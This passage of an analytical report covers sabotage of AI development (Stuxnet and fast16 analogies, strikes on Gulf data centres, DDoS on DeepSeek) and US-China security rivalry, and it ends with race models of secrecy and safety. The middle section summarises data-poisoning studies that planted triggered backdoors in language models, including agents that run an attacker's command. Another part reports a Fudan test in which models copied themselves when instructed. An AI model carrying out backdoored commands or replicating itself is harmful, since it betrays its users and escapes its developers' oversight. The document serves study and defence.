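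Nobody knows how fast Iran would have expanded enrichment without the Stuxnet worm. Inspectors reported an unexplained halt to enrichment in November 2010, and *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report* (Albright, Stricker and Walrond, 2010) could only suggest Stuxnet as a possible cause. The attack clearly did not put a bomb out of reach. In January 2011, PBS (2011) reported an American estimate that Iran could make enough weapon-grade uranium for a bomb in about a year.

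Damage to an AI project could resemble ordinary breakdowns, as Stuxnet's did, but a saboteur could not count on causing lasting material loss. Stuxnet destroyed centrifuges, whereas corrupted training software leaves the chips intact, so the developer mostly loses time. The operators at Natanz also depended on instruments that the worm controlled, but an AI developer can copy a checkpoint to a separate computer and test it there.

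Discovering the sabotage also did some damage. Albright told CBS News that the attack "hit their confidence", and Zero Day reports that Iranian engineers came to distrust their own equipment. A laboratory that found an intruder in its training system might doubt every checkpoint saved since the break-in, including the sound ones.

### fast16

In April 2026 the security firm SentinelOne described another piece of sabotage software, compiled in 2005. According to SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026), the software waited for certain engineering programs to start, then altered them in the computer's memory so that they ran normally but produced wrong numbers. It also spread to other computers on the same network, so an engineer who repeated a calculation on a second machine would probably get the same wrong answer.

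SentinelOne could not determine which calculations the software was meant to corrupt. Symantec confirmed two of the target programs, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, which engineers use to simulate crashes and explosions. Symantec's *Fast16* reports that the software tampered with results only when a simulation showed high explosives compressing uranium, as in a nuclear weapon. It then lowered the calculated pressure. Zero Day's sources think the aim was to make a successful design look like a failure, though Symantec leaves open exactly what the users would have concluded.

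Albright is confident that the target was Iran, though he accepts that it could have been North Korea or possibly Syria. The timing raises some doubt about Iran, because American intelligence later judged that it had stopped its weapons work in 2003. Albright believes the work continued on a smaller scale, mainly through simulations. A leaked NSA tool contained an instruction for the agency's hackers to leave fast16 alone if they came across it. This suggests that the NSA or an ally wrote the software, but doesn't prove it.

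The Stuxnet and fast16 projects were under way at about the same time. According to Zero Day, Stuxnet's makers registered internet domains for it in November 2005 and tested it early in 2006. SentinelOne says fast16 predates Stuxnet by five years or more, but it seems to be counting from Stuxnet's discovery in 2010.

It is also unknown whether fast16 delayed anything. Albright thinks engineers would not have been suspicious of pressures that were 1% to 5% too low, but the software could reduce them by far more. Symantec found that fast16's makers had adapted it to as many as ten versions of the target programs, and had apparently added one older version after a newer one. The engineers may have noticed something odd, blamed the newer version and gone back to the older one, leading the saboteurs to target that version too.

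### Why a wrong result can do more harm than a crash

A crash shows engineers that something is wrong and roughly when it began, but a plausible wrong result may lead them to abandon a good design or spend months repairing a part that works. Albright expects that fast16 would have wasted time and money and set colleagues against one another. The victim also has nobody to retaliate against as long as it blames itself.

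Secretly corrupting a training run can set a developer back much further than crashing it. Suppose a developer saves a checkpoint every hour during a 90-day run. If saboteurs crash the run on day 60, the developer loses at most an hour's training, plus the time it takes to restart. If they start corrupting the calculations on day 20 and the developer notices on day 80, it loses 60 days. That assumes it kept the checkpoint from day 20 and can tell it is the last good one.

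However, the developer has a better chance of noticing sabotage than Iran's engineers did. By Albright's account, they relied on simulations without live tests, so they had little to compare the results with. A developer can test the model itself. It can also forecast the loss, because loss on clean data falls predictably as models, data and computing grow, as *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) notes. If runs without sabotage usually end within 0.5% of the forecast, sabotage that raised the loss by 0.3% would probably go unnoticed but achieve little, while a 5% rise would lead the developer to look for the cause.

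The small experiments that a laboratory uses to choose its methods may resemble fast16's targets more closely. Nobody can forecast whether a new idea will work, so a falsely poor result could make researchers drop a good idea. They might still discover the error if a colleague repeated the experiment on unaffected computers.

daily.dev's *20-Year-Old Malware Rewrites History of Cyber Sabotage* summarises a Dark Reading article in which researchers say that corrupting precise calculations remains a danger for AI training. fast16 itself could not do this, because it runs only on obsolete Windows computers. Its history also shows why the lack of known attacks on AI laboratories is weak evidence that none have happened. Someone uploaded a copy to a public malware database in 2017, and hardly any antivirus program flagged it. The first public analysis of fast16 appeared more than twenty years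 after its makers compiled it.

### Planting text in training data

Stuxnet and fast16 had to get inside their targets' networks. A saboteur might avoid this by publishing material that a developer later collects for training, which is known as data poisoning. This could plant a backdoor that activates only when the model's input contains a particular trigger.

In October 2025, Anthropic, UK AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, published the largest test of this up to then, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights), and gave larger models proportionally more data. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 altered documents through the data to see whether a trigger phrase would make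 the finished model write gibberish. Each altered document contained some ordinary text, the trigger phrase and then gibberish.

They measured this by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. If a model gives probability pₜ to the token at position t, the perplexity of N tokens is

exp[−(1/N) Σₜ log pₜ].

A model choosing among 50 equally likely tokens at every step has a perplexity of 50. The researchers counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by 50 after the trigger. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 in models of every size, but 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training data and 0.00016% of the largest's. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to poison a fixed share of the data, which would have made large models much harder to attack.

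Writing gibberish is simple and fairly harmless. Anthropic says in its summary of the study that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The researchers did make models answer dangerous requests after a trigger, but only by poisoning fine-tuning, a later stage that uses smaller and usually more closely controlled datasets. They did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage would survive the training that turns a raw model into a product. In a separate test, a backdoor that switched a model from English to German weakened as the model trained on more clean text.

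Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor could both cause harmful behaviour and survive later training. They poisoned data in the first stage of training for models of up to 4 billion parameters, then turned the models into agents using only clean data. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the largest model ran an attacker's command in 92.7% of tasks when the trigger was ordinary text that a user might type anyway, and in 10.5% when it was a rare string. A task counted if the model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts, so the success rate per attempt could be as low as about 8% for the ordinary trigger.

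That amount of poison was about 500,000 documents, or 2,000 times as many as in the earlier study. In a single training run with 2,500 documents and the rare string, Hu and colleagues' attack worked in only 1.4% of tasks. Making a model take harmful actions thus seems to require much more poison than making it produce gibberish, although the researchers did not look for the smallest amount that would work.

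Planted text also has to reach the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance for comments posted on web pages. They found comment sections on 3.4% of pages. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the comments they simulated, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters that developers use. Multiplying the three gives

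0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.0013, or 0.13%.

An attacker would therefore have to target roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 into the data, which is feasible with automated posting. But a developer can change its filters, and the attacker won't know which pages got through.

The two 2026 studies differ on how model size affects sabotage. Hu and colleagues found that backdoors worked better as models grew. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over another and found that larger models kept less of it after later training.

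| Experiment | Model size (parameters) | Poison | Result after clean later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | 600 million to 13 billion | 250 documents | Not tested for the gibberish backdoor |
| Graf and colleagues | 65 million to 1.3 billion | 0.001% to 0.1% of tokens | Preference faded, especially in larger models |
| Hu and colleagues | 600 million to 4 billion | 0.1% of tokens | Backdoor survived and was stronger in larger models |

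The trends may differ because learning a general preference is different from learning to respond to one trigger. All these models are far smaller than frontier models, so it isn't safe to assume that either trend continues at that scale.

Poisoning evades some of the protections that help against other sabotage. If the altered documents are spread through the whole dataset, there may be no clean checkpoint to return to. Ordinary tests do not help much either, since Hu and colleagues' poisoned models did as well as clean ones on tests without the trigger. People reading the data may also miss the danger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned examples that fail to create a backdoor on their own can create one when mixed with clean examples. Hu and colleagues put more trust in checking an agent's actions before they run, because a backdoored agent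 still has to carry out the harmful command.

Poisoning training data is a poor way to stop a rival's AI project. A backdoor does not slow training or make the model less capable, so it would be more useful for attacking the rival's users later. Poisoned text on the public web also reaches every developer that collects it, so a state could end up poisoning its own country's models.

### The Pravda network

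The Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Russian news websites, publishes on a scale that no laboratory experiment matches. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, estimated that the network produces more than 3 million articles a year. Few people visit the sites, so some researchers suspect that they are meant mainly for search engines and AI developers' web crawlers.

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about 33% of answers. Later that year, Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues reported in Harvard's *Misinformation Review* that four chatbots repeated Russian disinformation in only 5% of answers. These chatbots linked to the network's sites in 8% of answers, usually with a warning that the claims were disputed.

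Different questions probably explain much of the gap. NewsGuard asked some neutral questions, but in others it assumed the claim was true or asked for an article promoting it. Alyukov and colleagues found that the network's sites mostly appeared when a question was about something reliable outlets had hardly covered. This suggests that the network benefits more from thin news coverage than from any lasting influence on the models.

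Neither test shows that the articles changed a model during training. Many chatbots search the web before answering, so they can repeat an article published that morning. A developer could stop this by blocking the sites, without retraining the model. The network is an attempt to influence what chatbots tell people, but there is no sign that it has made any model less capable or delayed its training.

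### The strikes on Gulf data centres

On 1 March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres. Amazon said drones "directly struck" two in the United Arab Emirates and another landed near the third, in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*, the attack put two of the three zones in Amazon's Emirati cloud region out of service. Iran said it had targeted Amazon. The attack disrupted banking, payments and food delivery, among other services.

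Customers who could move to another region did not have to wait for repairs, but the sites stayed out of service much longer. On 15 September, more than six months after the strikes, Amazon announced that it could not restore data stored only in one of the Emirati zones. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) adds that the Bahrain region was still effectively offline. *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* (Tom's Hardware) reported that Amazon gave no recovery date and told customers to leave.

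These were general cloud facilities, and there is no public evidence that any of them was training a frontier model. The closest known link to AI is that the American military uses Amazon's cloud to run an unclassified version of Claude. The military did not disclose whether the strikes had affected its operations, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*.

The permanent losses affected data that existed in only one place. A developer that keeps recent checkpoints at another site would still have its model after a strike, although each extra copy gives thieves another target. The developer would then need somewhere to continue training. Suppose it has 90 days of training left, with the work split equally among four sites. If a strike destroys one, the other three can finish in 120 days. If all the chips were in the destroyed building and it takes six months to get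 others, finishing takes about 270 days, including the wait.

Iran's strikes caused the longest disruption of any of these precedents that outsiders can confirm, and they required no access to Amazon's network. But they could not be mistaken for an accident, and Iran was already at war when it launched them. A state at peace with a nuclear-armed rival would risk starting a war if it did the same. A second attack might also be harder. MAIM depends on data centres remaining vulnerable, but the Emirates began considering underground ones after the strikes.

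## China's account of American models and American attacks

Chinese officials, in turn, accuse American companies of building the most dangerous models and keeping them closed, and American agencies of breaking into Chinese networks. They have published some evidence for this but, like American officials, they sometimes claim more than their evidence supports.

### Chen Yixin's six risks

Chen Yixin, the head of the MSS, published an article on 13 September 2026 in *China Cyberspace*, the journal of China's internet regulator. He calls AI "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers" (translated by Cowhig, 2026, in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*).

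Chen lists six risks from AI, reported in 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026). The first is to political security, as hostile forces could use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumours cheaply. The second is cyberattacks. The third is espionage, both by foreign agencies that use AI to collect Chinese data and through Chinese users who enter sensitive material into foreign AI products. Fourth, he accuses unnamed countries of using trade blacklists, technical standards and closed models to hold others back. The fifth is damage to social order, for example when nobody can say who is responsible for an automated decision. The sixth is a change in warfare, such as the military use of AI in the United States and Israel's conflict with Iran.

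The six dangers do not include people losing control of AI, although the internet regulator called this a core risk in guidance it released the next day. According to Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), Chen sees the dangers mainly as matters of political control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and strategic rivalry.

Chen names Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. He argues that AI now finds software flaws and helps write malware so efficiently that attackers need less skill and money, which puts China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. However, he does not allege that anyone has used either model against China (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*), and he gives no example of an attack (Stan,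 2026, *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat*).

Chen's claim about what the models can do is better supported, though partly by British evidence. *Security Plan for AI Threats* (2026), by the Chinese security company NSFOCUS, cites Mythos's results on UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network. Mythos completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the older Opus 4.6. Anthropic had refused a Chinese think tank's request for access, so Chinese defenders had to rely on such results. The NSA, meanwhile, was using the model, so Chen had reason to worry even if he knew of no attack.

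Chen's argument about cost fits Chinese models better than the two he names. Anthropic gives Mythos only to selected organisations, but anyone can download Z.ai's GLM-5.3, including people who want to attack China. Chen also doesn't mention China's own hacking. Martin notes that a few days before Chen's article appeared, Anthropic had described a Chinese-speaking group that used Claude to find previously unknown flaws in a major security product. Anthropic identified two of the group's members as undergraduates at a university in Hunan.

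The best public support for Chen's warning about data leaving China is Anthropic's report that Moonshot forwarded camera footage from Chengdu to Claude. The user had chosen a Chinese service, so advice to avoid foreign AI products would not have helped them.

Other Chinese experts blame the way American companies control these models as well as what the models can do. Li (2026) writes in *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* that concentrating so much power in a few technology companies may intensify rivalry between states. Li works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with links to the MSS.

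### The attacks on DeepSeek in January 2025

DeepSeek (2025) recorded the disruption to its service in a public log. The company began investigating at 9.33 pm Beijing time on 27 January, a week after it released R1. Shortly after midnight it blamed "large-scale malicious attacks" and limited new registrations, though existing users could still log in. The log ends on 8 February and does not name an attacker or describe the traffic. Chinese security companies have published more technical detail about the attacks.

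NSFOCUS and XLab, a laboratory at the Chinese security company QiAnXin, reported distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks on DeepSeek, in which many machines send a service so much traffic that its real users cannot get through. Such an attack can interrupt a chatbot but does not give the attacker the model. XLab also saw attempts to guess passwords. The table combines NSFOCUS's findings, from *The Undercurrent Behind the Rise of DeepSeek* (2025), with XLab's, from two Global Times articles, *DeepSeek faces surging cyberattacks, US IPs among thousands targeting Chinese AI start-up* (2025) and *Cyberattacks against DeepSeek escalate with botnets joining, command surging over 100 times* (2025).

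| Date in January 2025 | Observer | Main traffic | Location of the addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 28 | NSFOCUS | Reflected traffic | 20% United States, 17% Britain, 9% Australia, the rest elsewhere |
| 27 to 29 | XLab | Requests sent through proxies | Mostly the United States, Singapore, the Netherlands, Germany and China |
| 28 | XLab | Password guessing | All in the United States, half of them VPN exits |
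| 30 | XLab | Two networks of hijacked devices | Not given |

None of these addresses has to belong to the attacker. In a reflection attack, the attacker sends small requests to badly configured servers and forges the victim's address as the sender. The servers send much larger replies to the victim, which sees only the servers' addresses. A proxy or VPN (a service that passes on a customer's internet traffic) likewise shows its own address, and a hijacked device shows its owner's. NSFOCUS's percentages may therefore reflect where attackers can find usable servers more than where the attackers were.

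Chinese state media used the attackers' IP addresses to blame the United States for the cyberattacks on DeepSeek. Yeni Şafak's *Cyberattacks targeting DeepSeek originated in US, claims China's state media* (2025) quotes an expert who told the state broadcaster CCTV that all the attacking IP addresses were American. XLab had said this only about the password guessing, and it found that some of the other traffic came from inside China. The BBC could not verify the claim about American addresses, according to Saudi Gazette's *China's DeepSeek AI under 'large-scale malicious attacks'* (2025).

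XLab also pointed out that the attacks on 28 January peaked between 3 and 4 am in Beijing, which is 2 to 3 pm in New York. But that is also early evening in London and late evening in Moscow, and attackers can schedule their traffic for any hour. XLab itself suggested that the attackers may have wanted to disrupt the service for users abroad.

NSFOCUS concluded that a professional team was probably responsible, partly because the attackers followed DeepSeek when it moved its service to a new internet address. This is weak evidence because attackers can use a website's name to find its new address, just as users' computers do. The new wave of attacks NSFOCUS recorded began about 13 hours after DeepSeek's announcement, which left plenty of time to do this.

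Some outsiders wondered whether the attacks had caused the outage. Ilia Kolochenko, the head of the security firm ImmuniWeb, told SC Magazine UK that DeepSeek might simply have had more legitimate users than it could serve. Two companies saw hostile traffic, so DeepSeek did not invent the attacks, but how much of the disruption they caused is less clear. NSFOCUS recorded an attack on the API at 6.09 pm on 27 January. If it lasted the average 35 minutes, it ended nearly three hours before DeepSeek began investigating. The surge of proxy requests that XLab reported fits the outage better, but those requests imitated ordinary users, so they are the easiest to confuse with real demand.

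### Who was behind the hired botnets?

The attackers on 30 January used two botnets, networks of hijacked devices under one operator's control. XLab identified the botnets as HailBot and RapperBot and believed the attackers had hired them. Seven months later, American prosecutors charged Ethan Foltz, a 22-year-old from Oregon, with running RapperBot. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Alaska alleges in *Oregon man charged with administering “Rapper Bot” DDoS-for-hire Botnet* that he sold access to between 65,000 and 95,000 hijacked devices, such as home routers and video recorders.

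An American, Foltz, probably ran one of the botnets that attacked DeepSeek, but this is not evidence that the US government was behind the attack. The alleged victims included a US government network, and military investigators traced Foltz. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reports that the botnet's most lucrative and frequent customers extorted money from online businesses, many of them gambling companies based in China. China had more victims than any other country.

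Investigators may never learn who ordered the attack on DeepSeek. According to KrebsOnSecurity, Foltz admitted to deleting the records of users and attacks about once a week. The surviving records begin in April 2025, more than two months after the attack. The customer could have been an extortionist, a commercial rival or an intelligence agency.

The software also offers few clues. Both botnets descend from Mirai, whose source code leaked in 2016. Xiao Xinguang, chairman of the Chinese security company Antiy, told the Chinese-language newspaper 环球时报 that such reuse makes the groups hard to trace. He nevertheless judged that RapperBot's makers had an American cultural background, which the arrest later supported. He also called HailBot's makers hostile to China because of text in their code. Antiy's *Analysis of Three Variants of the HailBot Botnet Attacking DeepSeek* records that this text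 included "hail china mainland". Some later samples had different wording. The phrase could be praise, mockery or an attempt to mislead investigators, so it is weak evidence of who wrote it.

XLab said that state-backed hackers sometimes attack technology companies, but it did not accuse the American government. 环球时报 went further and put a warning about a "state-level" hidden hand above its discussion of attacks on Chinese products.

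### Two accusations against American agencies

China's computer emergency team, CNCERT, accused the United States more directly in December 2024, saying it suspected an American intelligence agency of stealing trade secrets from two Chinese organisations. One was an advanced materials research institute, where the intruders infected more than 270 computers through the server that distributed software updates. The other was a large company working on smart energy and digital information, where the intruders entered through Microsoft's Exchange email software and then attacked more than 30 other devices. CNCERT did not name either organisation, and neither description suggests a developer of frontier models.

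CNCERT's fuller reports in January 2025 blamed the United States partly because of when the intruders worked. The intruders were active mainly from 10 am to 8 pm US Eastern time, Monday to Friday, and not on major American holidays. The hours alone would also fit people in Canada or Brazil. The holidays are a better clue, but a careful intruder could fake both. American investigators have used similar evidence about working hours against Chinese hackers. CNCERT's accusation came while the United States was blaming China for Salt Typhoon, a large intrusion into American telephone companies.

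The MSS made a more detailed accusation in October 2025, saying the NSA had broken into the National Time Service Center in Xi'an, which keeps and broadcasts China's standard time. Banks, power grids and communications networks depend on accurate time. According to the MSS, the NSA began in March 2022 by exploiting a flaw in a foreign brand of phone to spy on the centre's staff. From April 2023 it used stolen passwords to enter the centre's computers, and between August 2023 and June 2024 it used 42 hacking tools against the internal network. The MSS said the intruders also tried to reach a high-precision timing system, which they might later have been able to disable.

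CNCERT described some of the tools and said one closely resembled DanderSpritz, hacking software that leaked from the NSA in 2017. Shared code is stronger evidence than working hours, but other hackers have had years to study and copy the leaked software. Outside researchers would need the samples from Xi'an to judge how close the match is. The MSS accused the intruders of preparing to cause disruption but did not claim that they had changed China's time. As Buchanan's argument suggests, they may only have been spying.

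The NSA said it neither confirms nor denies allegations about its operations. The American embassy called China the most active and persistent cyber threat to American networks. Neither response rebuts the evidence. China's accusation is plausible, because Snowden's documents showed that the NSA had broken into Chinese networks, but the public evidence does not prove this case.

### Chinese tests of American models

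Chinese researchers also test American models, usually alongside Chinese ones. At the end of 2024, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai gave Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 software that let them run commands, then told each model to make a working copy of itself. Llama succeeded in 50% of trials and Qwen in 90%. The team could run the test because both companies had published their models' weights. Since the models were instructed to do this and had access to their own files, the experiment did not show that they would choose to copy themselves or could escape from a guarded laboratory.

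In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a framework for managing severe risks. Under the framework, a model that reaches the yellow line needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and one that crosses the red line should not be developed or deployed further until its risk falls. The laboratory then applied the framework to Chinese and American models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion and self-replication.

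No model crossed a red line, and none reached the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most reached the yellow line for persuasion because they were good at changing people's opinions. The laboratory could not rule out that most had also reached it for biological and chemical risks. The tested models came out before Mythos, and a model that can take over a simulated company network could well get a different result for cyberattacks.

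Concordia AI began more regular monitoring in November 2025, covering 50 models from 15 companies. It tested both what a model can do and whether it refuses harmful requests, because a capable model with weak safeguards is riskier than either result alone would suggest. The highest risk scores had risen over the previous year in all four areas monitored: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control.

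These projects set out only to measure risk, whereas CAISI's assessments also estimate how far Chinese models are behind American ones. The Chinese researchers therefore have less reason to rank the two countries. But Shanghai AI Laboratory also develops models and depends on the state, so it has a stake in the results. Chinese testers have to examine closed American models through an API, with the owner's filters in place.

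### China's protective measures

China limits foreign AI tools mainly by controlling which services may operate. According to Martin, companies must pass a government security review and register before offering an AI service to the public. Chen's warning about foreign products also applies to people who access Claude through the grey market.

In February 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. The officials feared that travellers might reveal confidential information, or that American authorities might detain an executive to use in negotiations. Those who still went had to report their plans beforehand and describe their trips afterwards. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, but its report fits the MSS's public warnings, some of them translated by Cowhig, about foreign spies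 who approach Chinese experts abroad. Such limits could prevent some leaks of know-how, but they also make it harder for Chinese researchers to learn from foreign colleagues.

China's amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. 邹 (2026), in *以网络安全法治护航人工智能健康发展*, quotes its new clause on AI, which supports research and computing infrastructure and calls for better risk monitoring and security oversight. The clause sets no capability threshold above which a developer needs permission to publish or export a model. The amendments also raise the maximum fine to 10 million yuan for network operators whose failures cause especially serious harm. The regulator's September framework, which is guidance rather than law, gives more attention to AI agents and loss of control.

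China's leaders also have a political reason not to restrict exports of their own models too tightly. 新华社's *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026) reports that in July 2026 President Xi Jinping urged countries to oppose stretching the idea of national security in AI. In the same speech he called for AI to remain under human control at all times. A broad ban on publishing strong models would be hard to reconcile with his criticism of other countries' restrictions.

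Companies and universities are preparing for stronger attacks too. *Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026) describes how they are training specialists and building AI agents to counter models like Mythos. It also reports that they are improving their offensive abilities, so an American observer might find these preparations as alarming as Chen finds Mythos.

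### What changes when the weights are public

A foreign intelligence service has no reason to steal weights that anyone can download. China's secrets are therefore the models its companies have not released, the methods they used and the data they collected. This is one reason to restrict researchers' travel while letting companies give away their finished models.

Publishing weights also protects users from some kinds of disruption. An attack on DeepSeek's website in January 2025 could not affect copies of R1 that companies had already installed. A foreign government also cannot withdraw those copies the way Washington withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026. Chinese organisations can use a local model without sending their data abroad, which addresses part of Chen's concern about espionage.

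But an organisation that installs its own copy of a model has to protect it. In February 2025, QiAnXin's company magazine reported that 88.9% of privately installed large models were open to anyone on the internet without a password (奇安信, 2025). Outsiders could use them, and in some cases steal data or delete the model's files. QiAnXin sells security products and so benefits from such warnings, but the mistake is easy to make when organisations install models in a hurry.

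Nobody monitors copies of open models on private computers, which can help Chinese state hackers. Lee reports that the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 saw state-affiliated Chinese groups more than double their attacks after they began using DeepSeek and other open models. But a criminal could also use an unmonitored Chinese model to attack a Chinese hospital, and neither Z.ai nor the MSS could cut off that person's access.

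American companies with closed models can fix a safeguard for every customer at once, but they have to guard the weights for as long as the model is valuable. Chinese developers also have to guard a model's weights whenever they keep them private. During the two weeks that Z.ai withheld GLM-5.3's weights to improve its safeguards, a thief could have stolen a version without those improvements.

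## Whether rivalry makes developers more secretive or more hasty

Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks, which made the model safer but gave competitors more time to catch up. Any developer that stops to improve its safeguards takes this risk, so fear of rivals may make developers hurry. It may also make them hide their work. Researchers who model technology races have found that secrecy and haste are connected, because what competitors know about one another affects how many precautions they take.

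### A race in which precautions cost speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so taking more precautions lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

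A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. A team does not mind who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. This equilibrium depends on what the teams know. In the table, n is the number of teams and Δ is the winner's lead in capability over the second team. Safety is capped at 1, even where a formula gives a higher value. The last two columns apply the formulas to two teams with µ = 2 and e = 1.

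| What the teams know | Winner's safety | Safety in the example | Average chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | µ / (en) | 1 | 0% |
| Only their own capability | c / (en − e + 1) | c / 2 | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | Δ / e | Δ | 42% |

Suppose team A has a capability of 1.5 and team B has 1.2, and both know this. B could score 1.2 by dropping all its precautions. To stay ahead, A would have to lower its safety level to 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. If B's capability were 0.3, A could take every precaution and still win. If A knew only its own capability, it would choose a safety level of 0.75 against either opponent and accept a 25% chance of disaster.

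Knowing a rival's capability can therefore make a team either safer or more reckless. In this example it raises the danger on average, because the two teams are often close in capability. When teams know only their own capability, only a weak team takes large risks, and it wins only if its rival is even weaker.

The chance of disaster also depends on enmity and the number of teams. By the same formulas, halving the enmity lowers the last two figures to 19% and 23%. With five teams and full enmity, the three figures rise to 60%, 67% and 67%. Even in this model, openness is sometimes safer than secrecy. If µ and e are both 0.5, so that cutting corners matters more than ability and the teams are less hostile, the chance of disaster is 67% when everyone's capability is public and 78% when each team knows only its own. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that secrecy can make it harder to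 build the trust an agreement would need.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that fear of coming second can make players race no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be. If a rival is going to deploy a dangerous system anyway, a player that waits faces the same catastrophe and also loses the prize.

### Adding luck

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of that model but let luck affect the result. If state i has a performance kᵢ, meaning its capability minus its safety, it beats state j with probability

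exp(m kᵢ) / [exp(m kᵢ) + exp(m kⱼ)].

The number m is the race's decisiveness. A state that is 0.3 ahead wins 57% of the time if m is 1 and 95% of the time if m is 10. As m grows without limit, luck disappears and the leader always wins, as in the earlier model.

Accounting for luck can reverse the conclusion that secrecy is safer. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m, which is higher when luck matters less, is above about 6. When luck matters more, dropping precautions improves a state's chances only slightly, so even two states that know they are close have little reason to do it. States that learn they are far apart also compete less.

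Nobody has measured m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a new technology improves on an existing one and researchers are confident about how to make progress. Frontier developers mostly build on their previous models and can forecast how well a training run will go, which suggests a high value. But Washington's surprise at DeepSeek's R1 suggests a lower one. States act on what they believe about m, so exaggerated claims that progress is certain can increase the danger by themselves.

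The model also covers races in which the loser's precautions matter, as they would if several developers each released a powerful AI system. If both states' safety counts equally, enmity is at its maximum and neither state knows either side's capabilities, the states choose half as much safety as they would if only the winner's counted. This is because caution slows each state just as much as before but brings it only half the benefit.

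The historical evidence for the model is mixed. American scientists published their work on nuclear fission openly until around 1940, when they began to conceal it as a bomb came to look feasible. The American government later spent heavily on the project and went ahead with the first test, although one of its physicists, Edward Teller, had feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. In this case, secrecy and haste increased together as governments became more certain that the bomb would work.

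The missile race of the 1950s fits the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues less well. The Soviet Union exaggerated its arsenal, and the US Air Force privately believed the Soviets were far ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that credible information would have prevented a dangerous race. In 1961 the United States, which had 40 long-range missiles, learned that the Soviet Union had four. Their model predicts that such a large, known gap would calm the competition, but by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 of the missiles.

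### What spying would do to the race

Neither model includes espionage, which Emery-Xu and colleagues leave for later research. But both imply that accurate intelligence about a rival's progress could reduce haste if the rival is far behind and increase it if the rival is close. News that a rival is far behind helps only if leaders act on it. Albert Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. But the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks even after it was clear that Germany would lose the war, according to the former nuclear planner Daniel Ellsberg, whom Emery-Xu and colleagues cite.

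Spies can also steal methods or model weights, which narrows the gap itself. Soviet espionage probably brought forward the Soviet bomb by a year or two. In the two-team example, suppose B steals enough to raise its capability from 0.3 to 1.2. If A finds out, it cuts its safety from 1 to 0.3, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 70%. If A does not find out, it keeps full precautions and scores 0.5. B can then win with a safety level of almost 0.7, so the chance of disaster is about 30%. This example goes beyond the original model, which assumes that both teams have the same kind of information. The example suggests that a theft can be most dangerous once the victim discovers it, as with the intrusions Buchanan studied.

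CAISI's published estimates of how far Chinese models lag give both governments some of this information without spying, and should reassure Washington. But neither government can be sure how close the race is between unreleased models.

### Who is the secrecy aimed at?

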